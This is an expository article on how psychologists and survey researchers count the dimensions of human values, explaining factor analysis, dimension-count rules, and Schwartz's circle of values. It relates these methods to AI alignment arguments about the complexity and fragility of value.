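# How many dimensions do human values have? Evidence from psychology and survey research

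## What it means to count the dimensions of human values

Psychologists and survey researchers have tried for decades to find out how many independent dimensions underlie the many things people say they value. They ask many people to respond to a list of statements, look at which answers go together, and infer a smaller set of underlying variables from the pattern. Depending on the questionnaire and the method, they usually find between two and about twenty. The number matters for AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems whose goals people would find acceptable, because if human values have only a handful of dimensions, they might be fairly easy to specify or to find by training. How much the surveys support that hope depends on what exactly the researchers are counting.

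### How a questionnaire records a value

Researchers use the word "value" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where it can mean almost anything a person approves of. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2023) defines values as "desirable, transsituational goals, varying in importance", by which people guide their lives. "Transsituational" means that these goals are broad enough to apply across situations.

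A value must be "transsituational", meaning that it applies across different situations. Honesty qualifies because it can matter at work, in sport and among strangers. Surveys have often measured values by using narrower wishes, such as wanting the government to fight rising prices. Schwartz objects that the answers shift with the state of the economy. He cites Clarke and colleagues (1999), who replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" in a standard four-question test and found that the number of people classified as "materialists" changed substantially.

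The phrase about varying importance matters too, because most choices serve some values and work against others. In Schwartz's example, going to church may express tradition and conformity but leave less room for pleasure and novelty. The importance a person gives each value guides the choice.

Researchers can't observe these weights directly, so they use questionnaires. The European Social Survey, which interviews samples of the population in many countries, uses 21 short portraits that Schwartz designed. Each portrait is an item, meaning a single question or statement in a questionnaire. One item begins "It is important to him to be rich" and then mentions money and expensive things. Another begins "He strongly believes that people should care for nature". Women read the same portraits with "she". Respondents rate how much the person is like them by ticking one of six boxes, from "very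 much like me" to "not like me at all", and researchers record the answer as a number from 1 to 6. Schwartz preferred portraits to a list of abstract words because people with little schooling had found such words hard to rate.

Researchers use two statistical ideas to turn these ticks into evidence about dimensions. The first is variance, which measures how much respondents differ in their answers to an item. It is the average squared distance from the mean answer. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the answers. In pilot studies in Britain and the Netherlands, the standard deviations of the 21 items ranged from 0.98 to 1.75, so respondents' answers were typically about one to two boxes from the average.

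Survey designers need that spread, so when nearly everyone endorsed an item and the answers hardly differed, Schwartz's team sometimes added the word "very" to the portrait. One item, for example, describes a man who finds it "very important" to help the people around him. Most respondents would say they resemble someone who finds helping important, but fewer see themselves in someone who finds it very important, so the answers vary more.

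Correlation measures whether the answers to two items rise and fall together across respondents. To calculate it, each respondent's two answers are converted into the number of standard deviations they fall above or below the item's average. The correlation is the product of these two numbers, averaged over all respondents. It ranges from −1 to +1. It is positive if people who score above average on one item tend to score above average on the other, negative if they tend to score below average on the other, and near zero if one score doesn't help predict the other.

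Schwartz gives examples from a group of Israeli students who completed two of his questionnaires. After he adjusted for each student's general tendency to give high or low ratings, the importance of power on one questionnaire had a correlation of 0.39 with achievement on the other, −0.43 with universalism (his name for concern for all people and for nature) and −0.02 with stimulation (the wish for novelty and excitement). These correlations are moderate at most. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common, so the measures of power and achievement share about 15% of their variance.

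A negative correlation between power and universalism means that students who value power more than average tend to care less about other people than the average student does. They may still care a good deal, because the average may be high. These students gave universalism a mean rating of 3.96 and power a mean of 3.00 on the six-point scale of the portraits. If every student had rated universalism half a point higher, all the correlations would have stayed the same, because they depend only on distances from the average. If every student had given universalism the same rating, its correlation with power could not have been computed.

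### Three things that "the number of dimensions" can mean

The number of dimensions of human values can mean the number of ways in which people differ in what they value. It can also mean the number of distinct things people care about, whether or not they differ over them. Some writers, mostly in computer science and AI, use it to mean the length of a full description of what people care about.

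Suppose a landlord asks a hundred tenants to rate the importance of twelve features of a flat. All hundred give top marks to nine of them, including running water, heating, safe wiring, a dry roof and a door that locks. They disagree only about nightlife, nearness to the centre and quiet. Tenants who want nightlife also want to be near the centre and care less about quiet. The landlord can therefore predict all twelve of a tenant's ratings from one number, the tenant's place on a scale from lively to peaceful. The tenants care about twelve things but differ along only one dimension. Fully describing what they want would take hundreds of pages, because safe wiring alone takes a chapter of the building code to specify.

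A short description can also cover many things. Forty sockets in a building can fail separately, but "every socket must work" is a short sentence. Computer scientists define the length of a description precisely as the length of the shortest program that would produce the thing described, and call it Kolmogorov complexity. It is low for a long list that follows from a simple rule and high for a long list of unrelated facts.

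People can do without some of the things they care about. A tenant who likes nightlife may accept a flat on a quiet street, but probably not one without running water. The relevant unit for deciding what an AI system's goal would have to get right is therefore the value constraint. This is a requirement that a goal must meet to be acceptable to people, and that meeting the other requirements does not guarantee. Heating and a watertight roof are two constraints, since a flat can have either without the other. "Running water" and "a tap that delivers water" are only one, because a flat with a working tap already has running water.

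### Complexity and fragility

The view that human values are complex is an old one in the alignment debate. Its best-known defender is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky (2016) states it as a claim about description length. He argues that if someone had to write down an AI system's complete goal in advance, so that the system would act acceptably without ever consulting people again, the goal would have to contain a great deal of information, and that any simple goal would almost certainly be wrong. The claim does not cover systems that keep learning what people want or that ask when they are unsure.

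To make the complexity claim plausible, Yudkowsky borrows the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, a just distribution of goods, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation. One could object that some of these matter only as means to others, for example that freedom matters only because it makes people happier. Yudkowsky replies that this reduction works only for an agent with limited options, which may well give people somewhat more freedom to make them somewhat happier. A very powerful agent that cared only about happiness would instead produce a large number of brains and set them to maximum happiness, with no need for freedom. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can prove the complexity claim conclusively without first settling what makes a value judgement correct.

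The first part of his claim is that value consists of many independent facts which no simple rule generates. He imagines a programmer trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After correction it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more correction a human being in a perfect simulation. The programmer then has to explain that friendships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a friendship good. At each step the programmer wants something that did not follow from what he had said before. If those wants are indispensable, each is a value constraint.

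Yudkowsky also argues that no clever principle will shorten the list, and he cites Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce all value to pleasure as a failure. Finally, he argues that value is fragile, meaning that a small error in the description can lose most of it. If an exact specification took 1,000 bytes, an AI with 950 of them might achieve none of the value rather than 95 per cent of it. The missing bytes could be the ones specifying that somebody must be conscious to experience the good life.

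Yudkowsky had already argued for fragility in the essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), where his main example was boredom. A mind with almost all human values but no dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. He also describes a mind that enjoys feeling that it has made a discovery or helped a friend but doesn't care whether it has, and a mind that makes real discoveries without consciously experiencing them. He thinks each of these omissions would make the future almost worthless, though he claims only that more than one omission could do this, not that every omission would. In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list of qualities, and says that losing any one quality on the list would remove most of the expected value of the future.

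Boredom is a contested example. In the discussion thread *What is human morals and metamorals?* some readers argue that any mind able to compete would need to keep exploring, and so would have something like boredom. If they are right, building a capable agent would automatically include this component, and it would not be a separate constraint. Yudkowsky argues that efficient exploration ends, and that most possible agents would search for a while and then keep exploiting the best option they had found. In his view, the human desire for continuing novelty is more specific than a general need to explore.

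### The small-target argument

If value has many parts and the loss of one can ruin the whole, a goal chosen without great care seems unlikely to be acceptable. A comment in the same thread compares hopes to the contrary with a belief that one's random lottery ticket will win, and gives the reason as "big space, small target, poor aim". The comment contains no formula, but the simplest way to make the thought exact is short. If a goal meets each of *n* independent requirements with probability *p*, it meets all of them with probability

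*p*ⁿ.

The probability that a goal meets all *n* requirements depends heavily on *n*. If *p* is 0.9, the probability is 0.81 for two requirements, 0.12 for twenty, and about 1 in 38,000 for a hundred.

"Independent" has a stronger meaning in the formula than in the definition of a value constraint. Under the definition, two requirements are separate constraints as long as meeting one does not guarantee meeting the other. The formula also requires that meeting one does not make the other more likely. It simplifies by giving every requirement the same *p*. Another comment in the thread rates the chance that a carelessly programmed AI would have some analogue of pleasure and pain as medium, and the chance that it would have analogues of human boredom or humour as low. If the probabilities differ, the formula becomes their product, which still shrinks as the list grows.

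### The case for a small number

Some people expect the number to be low. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a forum post, argues that human values are learnable only because evolution shaped human motivation through a few narrow channels. It uses a bound from Abbeel and Ng on how many demonstrations of expert behaviour a learner needs to infer the expert's goal. The bound grows with the number of features the goal depends on. With a planning horizon of about a hundred steps, it is about 20 billion demonstrations for a thousand features and roughly 200 times smaller for ten. The author says they are confident in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

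One commenter on the post objects that something with few dimensions may still need a long description. A language model may represent "elephant" by a single direction in its internal activity, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number. The direction works only because the rest of the model already encodes what elephants are. Another commenter agrees but answers that the description still cannot be enormous, since a model of about eight gigabytes holds a decent approximation of goodness along with everything else it has learned. He also guesses that if one could rate all possible actions by how good people think they are and analyse the ratings statistically, fewer than ten dimensions would account for most of the variation.

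Nobody has done that analysis on all possible actions, but survey researchers have done a similar-looking one on questionnaires, and the numbers they report are of the size he expects. They count factors. A factor is an unobserved variable that an analyst infers when answers to several items rise and fall together across respondents. Because researchers find few factors in surveys of human values, one could infer that human values have few dimensions. The number of independent requirements on an acceptable goal, the *n* in *p*ⁿ, would then be small, and the chance of meeting them all would be much better than Yudkowsky's picture of a tiny target suggests.

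## How survey answers are turned into a number of dimensions

To count factors, a researcher computes the correlation between every pair of survey items and uses the correlations to calculate a list of numbers called eigenvalues. The researcher then uses the eigenvalues to decide how many factors to keep, and chooses how to orient and name them. These later steps require judgment, so two competent researchers can report different numbers of factors from the same answers.

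A made-up questionnaire with six items can illustrate most of this process. Three items ask how much a person cares about money: being rich, owning expensive things and earning more than the neighbours. The other three ask about nature: forests, rivers and wild animals. In this example, any two items on the same topic have a correlation of 0.5, and every money item has a correlation of zero with every nature item.

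### Correlations and eigenvalues

The correlation matrix is a square table with a row and a column for each item. Six items have 15 different correlations, and the 21 portraits of the European Social Survey have 210, which is too many to find a pattern by eye.

Eigenvalues summarise the table. The analyst rescales each item to have a variance of 1, then finds the weighted sum of items that varies most across respondents. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights alone would inflate the variance. The variance of this sum is the first eigenvalue. The next eigenvalue is the largest variance among sums that are uncorrelated with the first, and the analyst continues in this way until there are as many sums as items. The eigenvalues always add up to the number of items, because each item has a variance of 1 and the sums together account for all of that variance.

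In the example, adding up the three money items with equal weights of 1/√3 gives a variance of (3 + 6 × 0.5)/3 = 2. Adding up the nature items in the same way also gives 2. The four remaining combinations are differences within a block, such as caring more about forests than about rivers, and each has a variance of 0.5. The eigenvalues are therefore 2, 2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5.

How many dimensions is that? A common rule keeps the eigenvalues above 1, which gives two dimensions that together hold 4/6, or 67%, of the variance. The rank of the matrix, which is the number of eigenvalues that aren't zero, is six, because nobody can predict a person's answer to one item perfectly from the other five. A compromise is the participation ratio,

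(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where λ stands for the eigenvalues. It weights each direction of variation by its size and so gives an effective dimension. If all six eigenvalues were equal it would be 6, and if one eigenvalue held all the variance it would be 1. Here it is 36/9 = 4.

The rank is nearly useless with real answers. Even a little careless answering makes every item partly unpredictable from the others, so the rank almost always equals the number of items. The participation ratio also counts carelessness as variation, but in proportion to its size. For *n* items scaled to equal variance, it equals *n* divided by 1 + (*n* − 1)*q*, where *q* is the average squared correlation between different items. It therefore depends on how strongly the items correlate overall, not on which items correlate with which.

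### The factor model

A weighted sum of items only redescribes the answers. Factor analysis makes a claim about where the correlations come from. Its model is

x = Λf + e.

Here x is the list of a person's answers, f the person's positions on the factors, Λ (lambda) the table of loadings, which gives the strength of the link between each item and each factor, and e the residual, the part of each answer that the factors leave unexplained. The model assumes that residuals are unrelated to the factors and to each other. Two items can then correlate only through the factors, and the covariance matrix that the model implies is

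Σ = ΛΦΛ′ + Ψ,

where Φ holds the correlations among the factors, Ψ holds the residual variances, and Λ′ is Λ with its rows and columns swapped. If the factors are uncorrelated, Φ drops out.

Two factors reproduce the example exactly if each item has a loading of 0.71 on its own factor and zero on the other. In this model, the correlation between forests and rivers is 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5, and the correlation between forests and being rich is zero. Squaring an item's loading gives the share of its variance that the factor explains, which is also 0.5.

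So half of the variation in every item is residual variance. Some of that is error, and some is specific to the item, as when a respondent rates rivers above forests because she fishes. A researcher can separate the two by asking the same people the same question a few weeks later. If the two sets of answers to the rivers item correlated at 0.8, about 80% of the item's variance would be stable. The nature factor explains 50 points of that 80, so about 30% of the variance would be stable but specific to the item.

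The weighted sums of the previous section are called principal components. Van der Eijk and Rose (2015) complain in *Risky Business* that applied researchers frequently confuse them with factors. Only the factor model treats its dimensions as causes of the answers, and this may be wrong, since many unrelated causes can produce the same correlations. In the example, the two components account for 67% of the variance and the two factors for 50%, because a component is a weighted sum of the items and so includes some of their residuals.

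### Choosing the number of factors

Under the Kaiser criterion, researchers keep only the dimensions with eigenvalues above 1, on the reasoning that a dimension should account for more variance than a single item does. According to van der Eijk and Rose, social researchers use this rule more than any other, partly because popular software such as SPSS applies it by default, but methodologists reject it almost unanimously.

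Chance is one reason to reject it. If the answers to different items were entirely unrelated, every eigenvalue would be 1 in the population, but in a sample some would land above 1 and others below. Caron (2025), in *A Comparison of the Next Eigenvalue Sufficiency Test to Other Stopping Rules*, gives an approximation for the largest eigenvalue that pure noise produces with *p* items and *n* respondents:

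(1 + √(*p*/*n*))².

With ten items and 778 respondents this is 1.24, so a sample without any factors would usually appear to have one or more.

The rule can also give different counts for components and factors. To get eigenvalues for factors, the analyst replaces the 1s on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with the share of each item's variance that the factors explain, which lowers every eigenvalue. If the correlations within each block were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the two large eigenvalues would be 1.6 for components and 0.9 for factors, so the rule would find two components but no factors. *On the Relevance of Assumptions Associated with Classical Factor Analytic Approaches* reports that in simulated data with four true factors and 200 respondents, the rule counted too many with principal components and tended to count too few with factor analysis.

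Raymond Cattell proposed the scree plot, in which the researcher plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and looks for the bend where the steep slope turns into a flat tail, like rubble at the foot of a cliff. Researchers keep the factors before the bend. The method does well in simulations, but plots of real data often have two bends or none, and people disagree about where to cut. Some also mistakenly count the bend itself as a factor.

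Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, compares the eigenvalues from the real data with those that arise by chance. A computer generates many data sets of random numbers with as many items and respondents as the real one. The researcher keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the average, or more strictly the 95th percentile, of the eigenvalues in the same position in the random data. *Re-evaluation of the psychometric properties of ATE following changes in euthanasia regulations* analyses a ten-item attitude scale with 778 respondents. The first three eigenvalues were 5.139, 1.179 and 0.872, and the corresponding random values were 1.229, 1.163 and 1.116. The second eigenvalue exceeded its random value by 0.016 and the third fell below its own, so the researchers kept two factors.

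A result that close could easily have been different in a new sample. *Improving the Use of Parallel Analysis by Accounting for Sampling Variability* (2025) proposes reporting the proportion of random samples that indicate each number of factors, instead of a single number. Parallel analysis also has one version for components and another for factors, and the two can give different numbers. For the hallucination questionnaire in *Multidimensionality of hallucination-like experiences*, the component version indicated three factors and the factor version indicated more.

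Other researchers look at fit, meaning how closely a model with a given number of factors reproduces the observed correlations. They add factors until the fit is good enough. An extra factor always improves the fit, so the number they end up with depends on how good a fit they require. With a large sample, a statistical test will detect misfit too small to matter.

In the six-item example, all these methods would find two dimensions, given enough respondents, because no eigenvalue lies between 2 and 0.5. Real questionnaires produce many factors with eigenvalues in that range. Each method compares these factors with something different (a single item, the slope of a curve, random numbers, or a limit on misfit), so one method may keep a factor that another drops.

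Different rules for choosing the number of factors can give very different answers. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) started with 103 candidate items about the fit between an AI system's values and its user's. The Kaiser criterion gave eight factors, parallel analysis gave six and the scree plot gave two. The researchers kept two. The third factor had an eigenvalue of 2.57, meaning it explained more variance than two and a half items, but the second had 7.58, so the third looked like one of the smaller factors where the scree plot levels off. They then dropped 88 items that loaded too weakly or on both factors. The remaining 15 fit two factors well, which is unsurprising because they were selected for loading strongly on only one.

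*Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) reports an even larger spread in the number of factors, using measurements of computer programs. Parallel analysis gave 21 factors, the Kaiser criterion five and the scree plot anything from two to seven, while theory predicted six. The paper tentatively kept seven, and notes that parallel analysis tends to overcount in very large data sets. With so many cases, random eigenvalues barely differ from one another, and even a trivial factor can rise above them.

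### How often the rules find a known number

Nobody knows the true number of factors behind a real questionnaire, so methodologists test the rules on artificial data. They choose the number of factors, generate answers from those factors, and check whether each rule gives the right number.

Van der Eijk and Rose generated 2,400 data sets, each with exactly one dimension. Each simulated respondent had a position on a scale from roughly 0 to 100, and each item divided the scale into five answer boxes with four cuts. A respondent at position 33 ticks the fourth box on an item with cuts at 13, 21, 29 and 36, but the first box on an item whose lowest cut is at 48. The simulation then moved some answers at random by a box or more. With ten items and a normally distributed population of 2,000, the Kaiser criterion indicated more than one factor in 55% of the data sets and parallel analysis in 36%.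 With five items, both did so in only 2%.

The extra factors appear because some items are more popular than others. An item that nearly everyone endorses separates the few people lowest on the dimension from the rest, while an item that hardly anyone endorses separates the few who are highest. Popular items therefore correlate better with each other than with unpopular ones, and the analysis finds two groups where there is one dimension. This can happen with value questionnaires because most people rate kindness high and wealth much lower. Polychoric correlations reduce the problem by estimating how strongly the opinions underlying the answers are related. They lowered the error rates in the ten-item case to 6% and 5%, but when most respondents were towards one end of the scale, the rates were still 33% for the Kaiser criterion and 16% for parallel analysis.

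With many weak factors, the rules tend instead to find too few. Caron simulated 24 items with between one and eight factors in 360 scenarios, each repeated 1,000 times. With one or two factors, parallel analysis and two newer methods found the right number almost every time. One of the newer methods, the empirical Kaiser criterion, raises the Kaiser threshold to allow for chance. The other repeatedly tests whether the next eigenvalue is larger than the factors already found would produce. With six or eight factors, low loadings and small samples, all the methods compared tended to miss some factors. A factor with three items and loadings of 0.4 has an eigenvalue of 1.32 if it is uncorrelated with the others, but pure noise on 24 items in a sample of 120 can produce an eigenvalue of about 2.1, so such a factor is easy to miss.

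*The comparison data forest* (Goretzko and Ruscio, 2023) tested the empirical Kaiser criterion and two methods that generate artificial data resembling the real answers. One of those two, the comparison data forest, also trains a machine-learning model to predict the number of factors. The table gives the percentage of data sets in which each method found the true number, with the best-performing settings.

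| Method | One factor | Three factors | Five factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Kaiser criterion | 99.8 | 85.2 | 75.0 |
| Comparison data | 92.4 | 88.6 | 78.7 |
| Comparison data forest | 78.3 | 89.5 | 85.7 |

The two methods based on artificial data agreed in 81.7% of cases, and when they agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time. They did badly when main loadings were between 0.35 and 0.5 and every item also had a modest link to other factors. In those conditions, no method in the comparison found the true number of factors in more than 59% of cases. This is a concern for applied research because Goretzko and Ruscio cite a review in which the average main loading in published studies was 0.32, lower than any they simulated, and another in which the median sample was 267 people.

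An earlier comparison, *How to determine the number of factors to retain* (Auerswald and Moshagen, 2019), found no single rule that did best for every kind of model. Correlated factors were harder to count than uncorrelated ones. The paper suggests combining rules, and collecting at least 500 respondents where the rules disagree. It also reports that non-normally distributed answers hardly affected most of the rules, which seems to conflict with the results for popular and unpopular items. The two findings may be compatible, because dividing a scale into answer categories at different points for different items does more than change the shape of a distribution.

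Neither Caron nor Goretzko and Ruscio based their main simulations on answers chosen from a fixed set of options. Value questionnaires usually combine such answers with many overlapping, weakly measured factors, and these two sources of error push the count in opposite directions. Readers can't tell from the reported number alone which error was larger. They can at least ask for the result from every rule for choosing the number of dimensions, and *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a set of guidelines for building questionnaires, recommends that researchers report all of these results.

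### Rotating and naming the factors

Even after a researcher settles on two factors, the data don't determine which two. In the example, the natural choice is a money factor and a nature factor. But turning both axes by 45 degrees gives one factor on which all six items have a loading of 0.5, and another on which the nature items have 0.5 and the money items −0.5. The first looks like general enthusiasm and the second like a preference for nature over money. The implied correlations are the same, 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 within a block and 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 between blocks. If T is any rotation, the loadings ΛT imply the same matrix as Λ, because (ΛT)(ΛT)′ = ΛΛ′. *An Overview of Statistical Data Analysis* (2019) calls this the indeterminacy of exploratory factor analysis.

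Researchers normally pick the rotation that makes the table of loadings easiest to read, with each item loading strongly on one factor and weakly on the others. The popular varimax rotation does this while keeping the factors uncorrelated. Oblique rotations let the factors correlate, which is often more plausible for values. Rotation doesn't change the number of factors, but it can completely change how people interpret them.

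The researcher then names each factor by reading the items with the highest loadings and looking for a common theme. Van der Eijk and Rose have little faith in this step as a check on whether a factor belongs, though one that makes no sense probably shouldn't be there. They cite Budaev, who analysed random, unrelated variables and showed how easily one could interpret the resulting factors in terms of the existing literature in his field. The rules for choosing the number of factors don't prevent this. Six items have fifteen correlations but only six eigenvalues, and Caron points out that infinitely many correlation matrices share any given list of eigenvalues. Most of these matrices have no meaningful factor structure, but a rule based on eigenvalues will still return a number for them.

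### Testing a structure stated in advance

In confirmatory factor analysis (CFA), the researcher uses a theory to specify how many factors there are and which items belong to each, and usually fixes all other loadings at zero. A computer estimates the remaining loadings and compares the correlations implied by the model with the observed ones. Chi-square (χ²) measures the misfit, but it also grows with sample size, so researchers mostly look at indices derived from it.

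One is the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA):

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))].

N is the number of respondents and df, the degrees of freedom, is the number of correlations minus the number of quantities the computer was free to adjust. If χ² is smaller than df, the index is zero. It measures misfit per degree of freedom, so smaller is better. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much of the misfit of a baseline model, in which no items are related, the proposed model removes:

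CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀),

where the subscript 0 marks the baseline. Its maximum is 1. McNeish and Wolf (2024), in *Direct Discrepancy Dynamic Fit Index Cutoffs for Arbitrary Covariance Structure Models*, give the traditional limits as an RMSEA of at most 0.06 and a CFI of at least 0.95.

For the six items, a model with separate money and nature factors has an RMSEA of 0 and a CFI of 1. A single-factor model fits best when it explains only the money items or only the nature items. Even then, its RMSEA in a large sample is about 0.28 and its CFI 0.50, so any researcher would reject it.

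Neither index measures how much of the variation in people's answers the factors explain. The two-factor model fits perfectly even though it leaves half the variance of every item unexplained. If the correlations within each block were only 0.1, it would still fit perfectly but leave 90% of the variance unexplained. A high CFI is therefore not enough to conclude that the factors capture nearly everything the respondents value.

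These limits are unreliable because they come from simulations of a few particular models. Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner (2023), in *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices*, argue that they hold only for settings like those simulated. In van der Eijk and Rose's one-dimensional data, researchers using ordinary correlations and a lenient RMSEA limit of 0.10 would have rejected the true one-factor model at least 90% of the time in every condition. Researchers also accept models they should reject. Goretzko and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating model fit of measurement models in confirmatory factor analysis*, reviewed 221 studies from one psychology journal, re-evaluated the models with limits tailored to each one, and concluded that many deserved criticism for their fit. Methodologists are still developing tailored limits. Liu, Liu and Okech (2026), in *Calibrating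 fit-index cutoffs for sparse ordinal CFA*, derive them for questionnaires in which few people choose some of the answer options.

### Drawing items on a map

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns the correlation matrix into a picture. It draws each item as a point and moves the points until items with high correlations lie close together and items with low correlations lie far apart. The most common version uses only the order of the correlations. If forests correlate more with rivers than with being rich, the point for forests should lie nearer to the point for rivers than to the point for being rich. A number called stress measures how badly the distances violate this order.

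The researcher chooses the number of dimensions before drawing the map. Adding dimensions always allows the same or lower stress, but researchers often stop at two if the stress is tolerable, because a two-dimensional map fits on a page. Answers shown on a two-dimensional map can therefore have more than two factors.

The two methods can give different numbers of dimensions for the same six items. A map needs only a line, with the money items in one cluster and the nature items in another, because every distance within a cluster is then shorter than every distance between clusters. The factor model needs two factors. Ten unrelated blocks of items would need ten factors, but they would fit on a flat map as ten separate clusters, as long as the mapping method allows equally uncorrelated pairs to lie at different distances. Two dimensions can therefore be enough to show which values go together,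 even when they are far too few to predict how a person will answer.

### Agreement and averages

So far the answers have reflected only what people value, plus error. But some people choose high ratings whatever the question, a tendency psychologists call acquiescence, or agreement bias. Suppose it adds a personal amount to all six of a respondent's answers, and that this amount varies across people with a quarter of the variance of an item. The correlations within a block rise from 0.5 to 0.6, and those between money and nature rise from 0 to 0.2. A researcher would still find two factors, but they would now have a correlation of one third with each other, and the largest eigenvalue would be 2.8. The researcher might infer a general factor behind all values, even though the correlation between the two factors comes entirely from agreement bias.

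The habit of agreeing becomes a separate factor when some of the questions are reversed. Suppose one money item and one nature item are reversed, for example "I would not mind if the forests disappeared". Reversal alone flips the signs of some correlations but does not change the eigenvalues. When the habit of agreeing is added, the third eigenvalue rises to 1.2, and the Kaiser criterion gives three factors even though people differ in only two values.

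To remove agreement bias, researchers often use mean-centring, which subtracts each person's average answer from all of that person's answers. This removes the bias completely if it adds the same amount to every item and all items point the same way. But each person's centred answers add up to zero, so any one of them can be worked out from the rest, and the data lose one dimension. Each item's covariances with the other items must also add up to minus its own variance, so every item that varies after centring has a negative correlation with at least one other.

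In the example, money and nature are unrelated before centring. Afterwards, every money item has a correlation of −0.5 with every nature item, and the Kaiser criterion gives a single factor with money at one end and nature at the other.

| Treatment of the six items | Eigenvalues | Number above 1 | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 2, 2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Agreement bias, all items in one direction | 2.8, 1.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 2 | 3.3 |
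| Agreement bias, one reversed item per block | 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Original answers after mean-centring | 3, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0 | 1 | 3.2 |

Centring can also remove real information. A respondent who rates all six things 5 and one who rates them all 2 both end up with zeros throughout. This is an improvement if the first respondent just tends to choose high ratings, but if she cares more about all six things, the analysis can no longer detect it. That hardly matters for explaining how people choose between values, but it does matter for finding out how many things they would be unwilling to lose.

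When *n* items have equal variances, centring makes their average correlation exactly −1/(*n* − 1), or about −0.11 for ten values. A negative correlation between two centred values has to be a good deal stronger than that before it can be read as a conflict between them.

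## Schwartz's circle of basic values

Schwartz's theory of basic values is the model of values researchers use most often, according to *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a scoping review from January 2026. Most studies that apply the theory work with ten values, but researchers in the same tradition, often with Schwartz as a co-author, have also counted two, four, seven, fifteen and nineteen. The theory allows this because it places values on a continuous circle and leaves open where one value ends and the next begins.

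### Ten values from three requirements

Schwartz first tried out his ideas on the 36-item Rokeach Value Survey and found seven groups of values in it. He wanted a set that people in every society would recognise, so he started from three requirements that every society has to meet: people's biological needs, coordination between people, and the survival and functioning of groups. In 1992 he published a list of ten values, each derived from one or more of these requirements. The table follows the derivation in *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values* (Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz, 2013).

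| Value | Goal | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Organism, interaction |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Organism |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Organism |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Interaction, group |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Interaction, group |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | All three |
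| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social norms | Interaction, group |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Group |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | All three |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Organism, group |

The three requirements alone do not produce ten values. The ten values use only six different combinations of requirements, and achievement, power and conformity share the same one. Only the goals in the middle column distinguish power from conformity, and the requirements don't determine those goals. Knoppen and Saris (2009), in *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values*, add that they knew of no study that had confirmed the derivation empirically, and that a value with several sources is hard to define precisely.

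Schwartz also suggested that the list might be exhaustive, since he could place virtually every item from existing lists of values in different cultures under one of the ten headings. Even an exhaustive list would not show that there are ten basic values, because one could also sort the same items under five broader headings or thirty narrower ones.

### From ratings to a circle

Schwartz's first questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, has 56 items, or 57 in a later version. Each item names a value and briefly explains it, for example "wealth" followed by "material possessions". Respondents rate how important each value is as a guiding principle in their lives. The Portrait Values Questionnaire replaces these abstract terms with portraits like those in the European Social Survey, and its full version has 40. Schwartz chose items to cover as much of each value's definition as possible, so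 broad values have more items. The Value Survey has eight items for universalism, from social justice to a world of beauty, but only two for hedonism.

He then mapped the items with multidimensional scaling (MDS), which places items closer together the more strongly they correlate. In samples from 20 countries, items for the same value mostly gathered in one region. The regions lay around a common centre like slices of a cake, in the order of the table, with the last value, universalism, next to the first, self-direction. Conformity and tradition shared a slice, with tradition further from the centre.

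Schwartz explains this order by the conflicts between values that arise when people act. Defying an authority, for instance, serves self-direction and stimulation but works against conformity. The closer two values are on the circle, the more positive their correlation should be, and values on opposite sides may correlate negatively. In the simplest mathematical version of such a circle, the correlation between two values is proportional to the cosine of the angle between them, so it is positive for values less than a quarter-turn apart, zero at a quarter-turn, and most negative for opposite values.

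Two lines through the centre summarise the map. One runs from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). The other runs from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Hedonism lies between openness and self-enhancement. Schwartz calls the four ends of these lines higher-order values, so "two dimensions" and "four higher-order values" describe the same structure.

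The circle can be divided equally well along other lines, just as factors can be rotated. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) also divide it into values with a personal or a social focus, and into values that express growth or protect against anxiety. They call all four contrasts dimensions, but the circle lies on a flat map, so only two of them can be independent.

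The map doesn't mark the borders between values either, so the researcher has to draw them. Schwartz wrote in 1992 that "our theory-based partitioning of the space is arbitrary," a passage he and his colleagues quoted twenty years later. He thought a later theory might replace it with a division that predicts more. In 2008 he and two colleagues compared the circle of values to the continuous circle of colours.

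If values form a continuum, the number of values depends on how finely people divide it, just as the number of colours in a rainbow does. Survey data then can't show that ten is right and nine is wrong, but they can show how many dimensions a map needs to place the values correctly, and whether people respond differently enough to two neighbouring regions to make a finer division worthwhile.

### Neighbours that correlate above 1

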